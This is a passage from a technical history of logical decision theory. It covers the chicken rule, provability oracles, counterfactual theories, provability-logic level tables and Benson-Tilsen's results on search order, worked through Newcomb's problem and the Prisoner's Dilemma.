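The agent therefore gives up, although action 1 would have paid 5 and action 2 nothing.

Slepnev hoped that the universes the agent can handle would roughly match the informal class of "fair" problems, in which utility depends only on the action, but he had no strong argument that they do. A universe that rewards an agent for having a particular algorithm is unfair, and for any decision theory, one can build an unfair universe that punishes it. A reader thought that problems where computing time affects the utility were less arbitrary and more important. For example, if the task is to cure death, fewer people die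 if the agent finds the answer sooner. Slepnev mentioned a tentative theory of Wei Dai's that covered some of these cases, but did not find it very convincing.

Another reader suggested assigning a utility of 0 to any action with no provable utility. Slepnev agreed that this could work, but he was reluctant to call the resulting agent optimal. Such universes often come from games between players in different positions, and he did not want to suggest he had a good solution for those games.

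Nobody can run the agent either, since no computer can replace the oracle.

### Utilities that are real numbers

In January 2012, *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* raised a problem with the last step of the algorithm, in which the agent compares the utilities it has found. Rational numbers are easy to compare because they have a standard form, such as a fraction in lowest terms. Real numbers have no such form, and two very different descriptions may refer to the same number. Which of two numbers is larger can even depend on the agent's action. If x is defined as 3 when A()=1 and 0 otherwise, the agent can't tell whether x is greater than 2 until it knows what it will do.

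The post claims that not even an oracle can decide in general whether two real numbers are equal. Whether that is true depends on how the numbers are described. If ordinary programs compute both numbers to any desired accuracy, a halting oracle is enough. One can write a program that computes closer and closer approximations until they show that the numbers differ, and ask the oracle whether it ever stops. But U() can itself call the oracle, and the same oracle may be unable to decide equality for numbers defined by such calls.

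The proposed repair is the agent from the previous section that searches for rational lower bounds on utility for a set number of steps. A commenter objected that an irrational utility has no highest rational lower bound, so the agent might stop before it has found the best action. The author replied that there is always a rational number between two different real numbers. If action 1 has utility π and action 2 has utility 3, then 3.1 is a provable lower bound for action 1 and exceeds every true lower bound for action 2, and the agent will find it with enough time. The time needed depends on the problem, and closer utilities require more precise bounds.

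The commenter suggested using intervals instead. The agent would prove upper and lower bounds on the utility of each action and act once the intervals no longer overlapped. If all the utilities differ, it would choose the best action without a time limit. The author had tried this and found that it fails in Newcomb's problem. If S quickly proves A()≠1, the agent has a spurious proof that one-boxing pays exactly 0 and a correct proof that two-boxing pays 1,000. It then takes both boxes, so everything S proved is true. The commenter answered that the chicken rule would prevent this, and the author eventually agreed that intervals could work with the rule. The agent with lower bounds needs neither the chicken rule nor an oracle, but it needs a time limit.

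Slepnev wondered whether an agent could compare two actions without proving a value for either. The agent might look for a proof that if one-boxing leads to some unknown utility, two-boxing leads to less. He thought this exact form would not work, but a similar one might.

### An agent that is a formula

Slepnev had only sketched how his proof carries over to other problems. In February 2012, Nisan (2012), in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, wrote out the proofs for an agent that is a formula of PA. The universe U is a formula that defines a pair of payoffs. The agent A depends on the code number of U and on an index i, which indicates whether its own payoff, Uᵢ, is the first or the second of the pair. It has two actions, C and D:

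```
A = D   if PA proves "A = C"
A = C   otherwise, if PA proves "A = D"
A = C   otherwise, if for some numbers a > b PA proves
        "A = C → Uᵢ = a, and A = D → Uᵢ = b"
A = D   otherwise
```

A appears in its own definition, but only inside sentences about provability, where its code number can stand in for it, so the diagonal lemma guarantees that such a formula exists. The definition does not mention an oracle, since "PA proves A = C" is a sentence of arithmetic and is either true or false. An oracle would be needed only to find out which. Nisan at first described the function behind A as computable and corrected this after discussing it with a reader. If A were computable, PA would prove which action it takes, which the first two lines rule out.

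A reader declared the work wrong because the numbers a and b appear inside a quoted sentence about provability, where a variable is just a letter, while "for some numbers" stands outside it. Nisan explained that the notation was shorthand for a function that inserts the numerals for a and b into the quoted sentence. Nesov considered this a minor technical inaccuracy. It created extra work, because PA then has to prove general facts such as "if x > y, then PA proves that x > y". Nisan added these proofs in the comments.

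Writing everything out showed that the proofs do not require PA to be sound. PA can prove A = C only if PA is inconsistent, and A = D only if PA + Con(PA) is inconsistent. The same conditions came up in the comments on Slepnev's post. If PA + Con(PA) is consistent, the agent never plays chicken, and in a simple problem where C yields a and D yields b, it chooses C exactly when a is greater than b. ZFC is therefore much stronger than necessary for this agent, since PA plus the axiom that PA + Con(PA) is consistent is enough.

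Slepnev had also claimed that his proof transfers easily to the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma. In Nisan's version, A₀ and A₁ are the same formula with different indices. Both players get 1 if they choose C and 0 if they choose D. If they differ, the one who chooses D gets 2 and the other gets −1. If PA can prove that the two always act alike, it can also prove that C pays 1 and D pays 0, and both will choose C. Nisan first proved this with Löb's theorem. Slepnev suspected that the theorem was unnecessary, and Nisan later found a proof without it, which considers three cases:

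1. PA is inconsistent. It then proves everything, and both players choose D by the first line of the definition.
2. PA is consistent but PA + Con(PA) is not. PA then proves its own inconsistency, and hence that both players choose D, so both choose C by the second line.
3. PA + Con(PA) is consistent. Neither player plays chicken, so if A₀ chooses C, PA must have proved that C pays it more than D. C can pay only 1 or −1 and D only 0 or 2, and a proof of any other value would refute one of the actions. The proven values must therefore be 1 and 0. These values occur only when the players act alike, so PA proves that they do. It then proves the same values for A₁, which also chooses C. The same reasoning works with the players exchanged.

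The players act alike in all three cases. PA can carry out the whole argument, so it proves that A₀ = A₁. If PA + Con(PA) is consistent, both players choose C.

The agent treats its two actions differently, since it chooses C only if it has a proof that C is better and otherwise chooses D. Nisan therefore also considered the same game with the effects of C and D exchanged, so that both players should choose D. Proving that the agent chooses D was harder, because it requires ruling out every proof in PA that C is better, while proving that it chooses C only requires finding one. Nisan first conjectured the result and proved it later. PA again proves that the players act alike, so it proves that C yields 0 and D yields 1. It can't also prove other values, because it would then prove that the agent doesn't take one of the actions. So there is no proof that C is better.

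A reader proposed a more flexible test: the agent would choose C if PA proved, for some number a, that C yields at least a and D at most a. This comes close to the comparison Slepnev had been looking for, and it also works for real-valued utilities. If C yields π and D yields 3, the agent can set a to 3.1, without writing down an exact utility or stopping at a time limit.

In a later set of slides, *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, Slepnev simplified the formulas further by making the agent and the universe single sentences of PA. In his example, someone offers the agent chocolate. The sentence A is true if the agent accepts, and U is true if it gets the chocolate. The universe is U ↔ A, and the agent is A ↔ □(A → U), so it accepts if PA proves that accepting leads to chocolate. PA does prove this, so A and U are both true.

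If the agent instead gets the chocolate exactly when it refuses, U ↔ ¬A, then A → U is equivalent to ¬A. If PA proved ¬A, then A would be true and PA would also prove A, which is impossible if PA is consistent. So A is false, and the agent refuses and gets the chocolate.

For Newcomb's problem, Slepnev wrote the agent as an ordered list of conditions. It one-boxes if PA proves that one-boxing yields the money from both boxes. Otherwise, it two-boxes if PA proves that two-boxing does. The later conditions cover getting only the 1,000,000, and then only the 1,000. Neither action can yield the money from both boxes, so PA can prove that an action does only if it also proves that the agent won't take that action. The first two conditions therefore have the same effect as the chicken rule, although the agent's definition doesn't mention the rule.

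## What the oracle changes in the counterfactual worlds, 2012

An ordinary program with a bounded chicken rule and an agent with an oracle both take one box in Newcomb's problem. In 2012, Nesov explained on LessWrong how they differ. Another forum member suspected that standard logic would not work for such agents, and that the number of inference steps would at least have to be capped. Nesov replied that the cap is automatic, because an agent without an oracle uses only the finitely many theorems it finds before it acts. The chicken rule keeps contradictions out of those theorems. The agent's axioms do contradict the assumption that it takes the other action, but it acts before it can derive the contradiction.

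With an oracle, the agent's theory is too weak to derive the contradiction. A stronger theory can prove that the agent never takes a certain action, but the agent's theory can't, so that action remains consistent with its axioms. Nesov wrote that the impossible worlds have actual models in this setting.

### Why every action has a consistent theory

The counterfactual theory S + A()=a is inconsistent exactly when S proves A()≠a, because deriving a contradiction from A()=a in S amounts to proving A()≠a. If S is sound, it proves this for no action a. If it did, the chicken rule would make the agent take the first such action it inspects, and S would have proved a false statement. S + A()=a is therefore consistent for every action a, and has a model by Gödel's completeness theorem.

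The theorems of S + A()=a are exactly the sentences φ for which S proves A()=a → φ. In Newcomb's problem, S + A()=2 proves that the predictor expected two-boxing, that the second box is empty, and that U()=1,000. Because the theory is consistent, it does not also prove U()=0 or U()=1,000,000.

| | Ordinary program with a bounded chicken rule | Agent with a provability oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Does S prove which action the agent takes? | Yes, but only by a proof far longer than any the agent checks | No |
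| Is S + A()=a consistent if the agent doesn't take a? | No | Yes |
| Does that theory have a model? | No | Yes, a nonstandard one |
| What keeps spurious proofs away from the agent? | They are too long for its search | S refutes no action, so there are none |
| Can a computer run the agent? | Yes, in principle | No |

(Both columns assume that S is sound.)

A program with fixed code can do different things in different models. Slepnev treats programs with a provability oracle as equivalent to sentences of PA, with a sentence □φ in place of each question to the oracle. If □φ is true in a nonstandard model although S has no real proof of φ, the agent follows a different branch of its code in that model.

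### What has to be true if the agent plays chicken

The argument above assumes that S is sound, which is more than it needs. The comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* showed that a consistent S can't prove A()≠a₁, where a₁ is the first action the agent inspects. S can formalize this proof, so it proves □(A()≠a₁) → □⊥.

For the second action, a₂, consistency alone is not enough. The corresponding result is □(A()≠a₂) → □□⊥, which one can derive in S like this:

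1. If □(A()≠a₂) and not □(A()≠a₁), then A()=a₂, from the agent's code.
2. If □(A()≠a₂) and not □⊥, then A()=a₂, from line 1 and the result for a₁.
3. □(A()≠a₂) → □(¬□⊥ → A()=a₂), from line 2 by the three conditions on □.
4. □(A()≠a₂) → □□⊥. If S proves that its consistency implies A()=a₂, and also proves A()≠a₂, then it proves that it is inconsistent.

The converses also hold. If S is inconsistent, it proves everything, including A()≠a₁. If S proves □⊥, it also proves that it refutes a₁. It therefore proves that the agent takes a₁ in response, and hence that A()≠a₂.

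So S + A()=a₁ is consistent exactly when S is. For S + A()=a₂ to be consistent, S must also not prove its own inconsistency. PA + □⊥ does prove its own inconsistency. As the previous section showed, an agent that uses this theory as S takes the second action it inspects. The only inconsistent counterfactual theory is then the one for the action the agent actually takes.

With a third action, the same steps lead to □□□⊥, and each further action adds another □. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses a tower of theories that makes the general condition easy to state. PA+0 is PA, and PA+(k+1) is PA+k plus the axiom that PA+k is consistent. If S is PA and the agent has n actions, all n counterfactual theories are consistent exactly when PA+(n−1) is.

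These results also describe the worlds in which the agent takes two boxes. Suppose the agent inspects one-boxing first. It can two-box either because of the chicken rule or because two-boxing has the higher provable utility, but S can rule out the second reason. If S refutes neither action, the only provable utilities are 1,000,000 and 1,000, and the agent takes one box. So in every model of S + A()=2, the agent two-boxes because of the chicken rule. □(A()≠2) is true in the model, and therefore so is □□⊥. But □⊥ is false, since otherwise S would also refute one-boxing, and the agent would take one box because it inspects that action first. In this world S is consistent but proves that it isn't, and the agent takes two boxes because there is a nonstandard proof that it won't.

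The counterfactual theory gives the correct payoff for two-boxing, but it also contains □□⊥, which is unrelated to the boxes or the predictor. Later critics built decision problems in which consequences like this lead the agent to the wrong action.

### The level table

A mechanical procedure can determine what an agent does in such models if the definitions of the agent and the universe consist only of statements about provability, joined by "and", "or", "not" and "if". A universe with finitely many actions and outcomes usually fits this form, because "U()=1,000" can then be treated as a single sentence and "find a u such that" as a finite list of cases.

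The calculation goes through levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each level, □φ is true exactly when φ is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every sentence □φ is true there, including □⊥. At level 1, □⊥ is false because ⊥ is false at level 0, but □□⊥ is true. If □ⁿ⊥ stands for ⊥ with n boxes in front of it, then level n is the level at which □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ is true and □ⁿ⊥ is false.

Gödel's sentence G, which states that G is unprovable, is a simple example. Its definition is G ↔ ¬□G.

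- At level 0, □G is true, so G is false.
- At level 1, □G is false because G is false at level 0, so G is true.
- At every higher level, □G is still false for the same reason, so G is true.

So G is false at level 0 and true at every other level, as is ¬□⊥, the statement that the theory is consistent. The two sentences are provably equivalent.

Barasz and colleagues use the same method for programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma and can read each other's source code. Their program FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. When FairBot plays against itself, the sentence F, "FairBot cooperates", satisfies F ↔ □F. F is true at level 0 because every □φ is true there, and at each later level because it is true at all the levels below. FairBot therefore cooperates with itself, as Löb's theorem also shows. Two of them wrote a computer program that checked the paper's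 results.

### Why the table is valid

The justification comes from provability logic (GL, after Gödel and Löb). GL consists of propositional logic, the operator □ with its usual rules, and the axiom □(□φ → φ) → □φ, which is Löb's theorem stated inside the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes its models as sets of "worlds", some of which are accessible from others. □φ is true at a world if φ is true at every world accessible from it. Everything GL proves is true at every world if accessibility is transitive and there is no infinite chain of worlds, each accessible from the one before. The levels meet both conditions because the worlds accessible from level n are the levels below it.

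Conversely, GL proves every formula that is true at all worlds of all finite trees of this kind, as Krister Segerberg showed in 1971. If a formula has no variables, its truth at a world depends only on the largest number of steps one can take from there, so a single line of levels can replace the trees. PA proves the arithmetical version of everything GL proves, so it proves every variable-free sentence that is true at every level.

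We can also justify the rule for □ directly. Take a sentence φ and a model of PA at level n, meaning one where □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ is true and □ⁿ⊥ is false.

- Suppose φ is true at every level below n. Those levels cover all the ways in which □ⁿ⊥ can be true, so PA proves □ⁿ⊥ → φ. Since □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ is true in the model, □ⁿ⊥ is provable there, and hence so is φ.
- Suppose φ is false at some level k below n. If φ were provable, PA would rule out level k, so it would prove □ᵏ⁺¹⊥ → □ᵏ⊥. By Löb's theorem, it would then prove □ᵏ⊥. This would make □ᵏ⁺¹⊥ true in the model, and □ⁿ⊥ with it, but □ⁿ⊥ is false.

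Each row of the table thus describes what happens in every model at that level.

The agent's definition refers to the agent only inside boxes. Its action at each level depends only on what happens at lower levels, so the table can be filled in from the bottom up. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved the fixed-point theorem in 1975, which guarantees that such a definition always has a solution without self-reference. For Gödel's sentence, the solution is ¬□⊥. *A primer on provability logic* adds that the solution is unique even among arithmetical sentences, so an agent constructed with the diagonal lemma must behave as the table shows.

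If PA is sound, □ⁿ⊥ is false in the ordinary natural numbers for every n, so they don't belong to any level. But the table still gives the agent's real action. As the levels rise, each sentence □φ can change only once, from true to false, and the definitions contain only finitely many such sentences, so from some level on the rows are all the same. In those rows, □φ is true exactly when φ is true at every level, that is, when PA proves φ. The agent's real action is therefore the one in those rows.

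An ordinary computer can do this calculation because GL is decidable. Slepnev lists this as an advantage of stating the agents in provability logic, which gives the same results as stating them in PA.

### Newcomb's problem, level by level

Suppose again that the agent inspects one-boxing (action 1) first.

| Level | Is A()≠1 provable? | Is A()≠2 provable? | Action | Reason | U() |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
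| 0 | Yes | Yes | 1 | Chicken rule | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | No | Yes | 2 | Chicken rule | 1,000 |
| 2 | No | No | 1 | Higher utility | 1,000,000 |
| 3 and above | No | No | 1 | Higher utility | 1,000,000 |

At level 0, everything is provable. The agent first asks about A()≠1, gets the answer yes, and takes one box.

At level 1, a sentence is provable if it is true at level 0. The agent took action 1 there, so A()≠1 is not provable, but A()≠2 is. The agent takes both boxes. The predictor runs the same code at the same level, so it predicts this and leaves the second box empty.

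At level 2, the agent has taken each action at one of the lower levels, so neither refutation is provable and the chicken rule does not apply. The agent then looks for utilities. A()=1 → U()=1,000,000 is true at both lower levels and therefore provable. Any other value for action 1 is wrong at level 0, and any value except 1,000 for action 2 is wrong at level 1. The agent compares 1,000,000 with 1,000 and takes one box for the intended reason. The same happens at every later level, and therefore in reality.

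The table shows how the chicken rule prevents spurious proofs. A false statement about an action's payoff is provable only if no level contradicts it, and a level can contradict it only if the agent takes that action there. The rule makes the agent take the first action at level 0, the second at level 1, and so on until it has taken each action once.

If the agent inspects two-boxing first, it takes two boxes at level 0 and one box at level 1, both times because of the chicken rule. From level 2 on, the table is the same as before.

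PA+2 is the first theory in the tower that proves the agent one-boxes. PA+1 has the axiom ¬□⊥, which excludes level 0, and PA+2 also excludes level 1. The agent takes one box at every remaining level.

The table also works for a universe that defeats the agent. In an example from the previous section, action 2 yields 0, and action 1 yields 5 if S is consistent and 10 if it is not.

| Level | Action | Reason | U() |
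|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Chicken rule | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | Chicken rule | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | Provable utilities are 10 and 0 | 5 |
| 3 and above | None | Action 1 has no provable utility | – |

Below level 2, the agent takes action 1 only at level 0, where it gets 10. At level 2, it is therefore provable that action 1 has a payoff of 10, so the agent takes action 1, but it gets 5. From level 3 on, action 1 gave 10 at one lower level and 5 at another, so neither value is provable and the agent gives up.

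### Nesov's hope and his second thoughts

Nesov at first expected the construction to be useful well beyond these agents. Commenting on Slepnev's 2011 post, he wrote that the chicken rule ensures that any theory S describing the world and the agent's place in it yields a consistent theory of each action's consequences. This seemed to him to "crack a long-standing problem in counterfactual reasoning", because one could start from any theory true of the actual world and obtain counterfactual worlds from it as consistent theories.

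In a follow-up, he found the construction less interesting than he had suspected, because one can get the same effect much more easily by replacing the agent with a program whose behavior S can't determine but which a stronger theory proves equivalent to the agent.

For example, let A() be a program that always returns 1. Suppose we replace it with A′(), which asks the oracle whether S proves a contradiction and returns 2 if so and 1 otherwise. If S is consistent, A′() always returns 1, and S + Con(S) proves this. But S can't prove A′()≠2, because it would then prove its own consistency. S + A′()=2 is therefore consistent, even though A′() doesn't use the chicken rule.

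It is hard to know what to replace. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs a disguised copy of the original program, and whoever performs the replacement overlooks it. S still proves that the copy returns 1 and that the second box is full, so it also proves A′()=2 → U()=1,001,000. The counterfactual theory is consistent, but it describes a world in which the prediction no longer depends on the agent's choice. Getting the right answer requires finding every copy of the agent in the universe, and Nesov pointed out that anyone who can do this has already solved the problem the construction was supposed to solve.

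Nesov saw one remaining use for the chicken rule. An agent might use it to make itself incomprehensible to S, so that nobody has to replace anything. Because the rule is part of the agent's code, every copy has it too, including copies that nobody has located. If S can prove that a disguised copy acts like the agent, it draws the right conclusion about the second box. But this works only for an agent that has the rule, and Nesov did not see how to do the same for an agent that one can study but not change. The rule therefore gives an agent a way to think about its own options, but an observer can't use it to work out what another program's options were.

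### Unpredictable, but predictable on a condition

In his March 2012 post on the diagonal method, Nesov used "countable diagonal step" for the chicken rule with an oracle and "finite diagonal step" for the version with a proof limit. An agent can use the step against other predictors as well as against its own proof system. A predictor built to be always correct can't make a prediction about this agent, so the step does not necessarily make predictions wrong.

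However, being unpredictable in every respect would hurt the agent. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents can cooperate if each proves that the other's choice will match its own, which is impossible if nothing about them is provable. Nesov answered that only unconditional statements, such as "the first player cooperates", need to be unprovable. The players need the statement "if the first player cooperates, so does the second", which can remain provable.

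In the comments he suggested that controlling an event might mean being unable to predict it outright but able to predict it given one's own action. In the level table for Newcomb's problem, for example, the contents of the second box differ between levels, so S can't prove whether the box is full, but at every level it is full exactly when the agent takes one box. The first box contains 1,000 at every level, so the agent doesn't control its contents. Nesov thought that an agent would want to control as many events as possible, and that its opponent's decisions were probably a good place to start.

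### Moving the decision into the theory

In May 2012, Nesov tried a different approach in *Consequentialist formal systems*. Slepnev's example with the program Q had shown that a source of valid proofs can lead an agent to take any action. Nesov concluded that if the proof system can override the agent's decision rules, perhaps the decision should be made inside the proof system and the agent should only carry it out.

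A theory can't choose actions, but one can think of it as choosing its theorems. Nesov proposed adding a "moral axiom" for every sentence φ and every utility u:

[(□φ → U()=u) and U()≤u] → φ

In words, φ is true if its provability would lead to the best possible utility. Here □ means provability in the theory that includes these axioms. The agent introduces a new symbol B with no meaning of its own. It takes action 1 if it finds a proof of B, and action 2 if it finds a proof of ¬B.

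Suppose that action 1 yields 10, action 2 yields 5, and no outcome is better than 10. If B is provable, the agent takes action 1, so U()=10. This is the best possible utility, so the moral axiom for B applies and B becomes a theorem. The agent finds the proof and takes action 1.

A reader worried that this would cause a problem with Löb's theorem, since the agent does whatever the theory proves it does. Nesov replied that the theory proves B, a bare symbol, and that the action is only a response to the proof.

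The main technical change is that the agent now reasons from an implication of the form □(A()=1) → U()=10 instead of A()=1 → U()=10. A proof of A()=2 makes the old implication vacuous because it refutes A()=1. To make the new one vacuous, the theory would have to prove that A()=1 is unprovable, and no consistent theory of this strength can prove that any statement is unprovable in it. This removes the usual source of spurious proofs without an oracle or a chicken rule.

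Unfortunately, the axioms are inconsistent for most universes of interest. A commenter showed this by applying the moral axiom to a contradiction, ⊥. Let v be an upper bound on utility that the theory can prove:

1. If ⊥ is not provable, then □⊥ → U()=v is true, because its first half is false.
2. The moral axiom for ⊥ then applies, and ⊥ follows.
3. So ¬□⊥ implies ⊥, which means that the theory proves □⊥.
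4. If ⊥ is provable, so is everything else. The theory therefore proves □φ for every φ.
5. With □φ established, the moral axiom for φ reduces to U()=u → φ, for every u.
6. If the theory can prove that U() takes one of finitely many values, φ follows in each case. It therefore proves every sentence φ.

After step 3 the theory is already unsound, since it asserts its own inconsistency, and step 6 makes the assertion true.

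Nesov accepted the objection and added it to the post. The commenter suggested replacing each axiom with a rule of inference, which would let one derive φ from the condition but not reason backwards from the falsity of φ. Nesov preferred to keep the standard rules. Another reader asked whether it would help to allow moral axioms only for symbols without content, like B, and got no reply.

Nesov had noted other problems. The axioms apply only when the agent can reach a known maximum utility. Once one applies, the theory implies that utility is at its maximum, so all the others apply too and the theory becomes inconsistent. This might not matter after the agent has decided, but it can prevent a decision when there is more than one best option. In a game of Wei Dai's, two copies of an agent receive the labels 1 and 2 and have to choose different actions, which they can do in two equally good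 ways. The theory could prove either of them, but if it proves both, it contradicts itself. It then can't predict what the copies will do, so it may never prove either.

Nesov thought that the change from A()=1 to □(A()=1) might be more worth pursuing than the rest of the proposal.

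## Is the chicken rule necessary? Results of 2014

Slepnev's 2011 agent has both an oracle and the chicken rule, so its success in Newcomb's problem doesn't show what each contributes. In August 2014, Benson-Tilsen analysed an agent that has the oracle but not the rule. He found that it can still take the 5 in the five-and-ten problem.

The oracle even makes this easier to prove. The Löbian derivation for agents without an oracle works only if S can prove that the agent would find a certain proof if one existed, and whether S can prove that depends on the details of the agent's search. An oracle answers yes whenever the agent asks about a theorem, so the agent learns that a proof exists without having to search for it.

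### An oracle without the rule

The agent has a list of possible utilities for each action. It goes through the list in order and stores the first utility that S proves:

```
A():
    for each action a:
        for each utility u on the list for a:
            if S proves "A()=a → U()=u":
                store (a, u)
                go on to the next action
    return the action with the highest stored utility
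```

If two actions tie, the agent takes the one with the higher number.

Benson-Tilsen makes two assumptions about the universe. The first is that utility depends only on the action, so any two agents that return the same action get the same utility. The second is transparency, which means that for each action, S proves the implication that gives its true utility. Newcomb's problem is transparent if the predictor runs the agent's code. Transparency fails in the universe where action 1 yields 5 if S is consistent and 10 if S is inconsistent, because S can't prove either value. It can also fail when several agents have oracles.

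In a transparent universe, the agent stores either the true utility of an action or the first utility on its list. If it stores a false value, S proves two different utilities for the action, and so proves that the agent does not take it. Every utility is then provable for that action, so the agent stops at the first one on its list. S can prove this lemma for each action.

### How an agent with an oracle takes the 5

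Suppose that the agent tries utility 1 first for the 5 and utility 0 first for the 10. S can then prove that the agent doesn't take the 10:

1. If S proves A()≠10, it proves every utility for the 10, so the agent stores 0 for it.
2. By the lemma, the agent stores either 1 or 5 for the 5. Both are more than 0, so it doesn't take the 10.
3. S can carry out steps 1 and 2, so it proves □(A()≠10) → A()≠10.
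4. By Löb's theorem, S proves A()≠10.

The level table gives the same result.

| Level | Stored for the 5 | Stored for the 10 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Takes the 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | Takes the 5 |
| 2 and above | 5 | 0 | Takes the 5 |

At level 0, S proves everything, so the agent stores the first value on each list. At level 1, the true utility of the 5 replaces the false one, because the agent took the 5 at level 0 and got 5. The agent never takes the 10 at any level, so nothing contradicts the claim that the 10 pays 0.

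S therefore proves which action this agent takes, even though the agent has an oracle, so the counterfactual theory S + A()=10 is inconsistent, just as it would be for an ordinary program. An oracle alone doesn't guarantee that each action has a consistent theory of its consequences. It lets the chicken rule cover proofs of every length, but the agent still has to follow the rule.

Some search orders happen to work. If the agent tries the value 7 first for taking the 5 and the value 6 first for taking the 10, it takes the 5 at level 0. At level 1 it stores the correct value, 5, for the 5 but still stores the false value 6 for the 10, so it takes the 10 and gets 10. This reveals the true value of taking the 10, so from level 2 on both stored values are correct and the agent keeps taking the 10.

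### The search-order theorem

Benson-Tilsen's theorem gives the action for any search order and any finite number of actions. Let uᵢ be the true utility of action i and fᵢ the first utility on its list. Leaving ties aside, the definitions are:

- Action k is *above* action i if uₖ > uᵢ, and *below* it if uₖ < uᵢ.
- Action k *dominates* action i if uₖ > fᵢ and fₖ > fᵢ.
- Action k is *safe* if it dominates every action above it and no action below it dominates it.

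If S is sound, the agent takes the only safe action. In the failed example, the 5 dominates the 10, because the 5's true utility of 5 and first utility of 1 are both greater than 0. The 10 is the only action above the 5, so the 5 is safe. The 10 isn't safe, because the 5 is below it and dominates it.

With two actions, the conditions for domination match the levels of the table. If fₖ > fᵢ, the agent takes k at level 0. If uₖ > fᵢ as well, it takes k again at level 1, where it has the true utility of k but only the first value for i, and nothing changes at later levels.

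To prove the theorem, suppose that the agent takes an unsafe action k. Since S is sound, it doesn't refute k, so the agent stores uₖ for k. The action k can be unsafe in two ways.

- An action i below k dominates it. S proves that if it refuted k, the agent would store fₖ for k. For i the agent would store fᵢ or uᵢ, both of which are greater than fₖ, so it would not take k. By Löb's theorem, S refutes k after all.
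- k fails to dominate an action i above it. The agent can't have stored uᵢ, which is greater than uₖ, so it stored fᵢ, which must be less than uₖ. Since k doesn't dominate i, fₖ is less than fᵢ. S proves that the agent stores fᵢ for i, and that it would store fₖ for k if S refuted k. The agent would then prefer i to k, so S again refutes k by Löb's theorem.

Both cases contradict soundness, so the agent's action is safe, and no other action can be safe. A safe action dominates every action above it, which makes those actions unsafe, and the actions below it are unsafe because they don't dominate it.

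Comparing the actions in a single pass is enough to find the safe one. Of any two actions, the one with the higher true utility wins unless the other dominates it, and the winner goes on to the next comparison. For example, suppose three actions have true utilities 5, 10 and 20 and first utilities 1, 2 and 0. The second action beats the first, which has a lower true utility and doesn't dominate it. The second then beats the third by dominating it, because the second's true and first utilities, 10 and 2, are both more than the third's first utility, 0. The agent takes the second action and gets 10, when it could have had 20 from the third.

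### Trying infinity first

Now suppose the agent begins each list with ∞, which it ranks above every number. No real outcome is infinite, so S proves A()=a → U()=∞ only if S refutes a. If S refuted any action, the agent would store ∞ for it and would have to take an action that S refutes, which is the chicken rule in another form. A sound S therefore refutes no action, and the agent stores the true utility of every action.

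In the five-and-ten problem, the agent stores ∞ for both actions at level 0 and breaks the tie in favor of the 10 if the 10 has the higher number. At level 1, S refutes only the 5, so the agent stores ∞ for the 5 and takes it. From level 2 on, the agent stores the values 5 and 10 and takes the 10.

According to Benson-Tilsen's corollary, an agent that knows only its actions and the possible outcomes can't guarantee the best result with any other search order. If the outcomes have an upper limit, that limit can replace ∞. The proof concerns the action i with the lowest first utility. If some possible outcome y is higher than that utility, another action may have y as its true utility. That action then dominates i, so the agent won't take i, whatever utility i would have given.

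The last step needs outcomes that can be arbitrarily large. If the only possible outcomes are 0, 5 and 10 and the agent has two actions, it can also succeed by trying 10 first for action 1 and 5 first for action 2. S then refutes action 2 only if action 1 yields 10, in which case the agent has nothing to gain from action 2. So an agent that can reach the best possible outcome doesn't need to act against every proof about what it will do.

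### Agents that search in other ways

The abstract of the paper MIRI released in October 2014 limited the corollary to "this class of simple agents", the ones that go through lists of utilities. Benson-Tilsen later proved a more general theorem, which he thought made the paper obsolete. The new theorem holds regardless of how the agent searches or uses what it finds. The agent can ask the oracle any questions of the form "does S prove A()=a → U()=u?", but it has no other information about the universe.

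The theorem again assumes that the universe is transparent, which here means that S proves at least one utility for each action. It also assumes that the agent halts and returns an action whatever answers it gets, and that U() halts whenever A() does.

Transparency leaves only two possibilities for each action. Either S proves exactly one utility, or it refutes the action and proves every utility. A "consequence profile" lists which of these is the case for each action. Since the agent's choice depends only on the profile, one can calculate what it does:

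1. Start with the profile in which S proves every utility for every action. Find the action that the agent takes in response.
2. Change the entry for that action to its true utility, and find the agent's response to the new profile.
3. Continue until the agent returns an action whose true utility is already in the profile. This is what the agent really does, and the last profile gives the oracle's real answers.

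An example agent has three actions, worth 5, 10 and 20. It plays chicken on actions 1 and 2, in that order, but values action 3 at 0 if S refutes it.

| Step | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every utility | Every utility | Every utility | Action 1 |
| 1 | 5 | Every utility | Every utility | Action 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | Every utility | Action 2 |

The agent returns action 2 twice, so it takes action 2 and gets 10. The calculation never uses the 20. If the agent asks about only finitely many utilities, the steps are the levels of the level table.

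The proof uses Löb's theorem twice. Let a₀, a₁, and so on be the agent's responses in order, and let aₖ be the first one that repeats an earlier action.

The proof first shows that if S refutes one of the new actions, aⱼ, it also proves that the agent takes an action before aⱼ. No action comes before a₀, so if S refutes a₀, it is inconsistent, as with the first action an agent inspects under the chicken rule. For a later aⱼ, suppose that S refutes it and also proves that the agent takes an earlier action. Using the same result for the earlier actions, S can then show that the profile is one of those in steps 0 to j. The response is therefore one of a₀ to aⱼ, and since S refutes aⱼ, it is one of the earlier ones. So whenever S refutes aⱼ, it can prove that if S proves that the agent takes an earlier action, the agent does take one. By Löb's theorem, S then proves that the agent takes an earlier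 action.

Next, suppose that S proves that the agent takes one of a₀ to aₖ₋₁. The profile must then be one of those in steps 0 to k. The responses to these profiles are a₀ to aₖ, and aₖ repeats an earlier action, so the agent takes one of a₀ to aₖ₋₁. By Löb's theorem, S proves that the agent takes one of these actions without the supposition. The real profile is therefore one of those in steps 0 to k. With any profile from before step k, the agent would take an action that S refutes, which is impossible if S is sound. So the real profile is the one from step k, and the agent takes aₖ.

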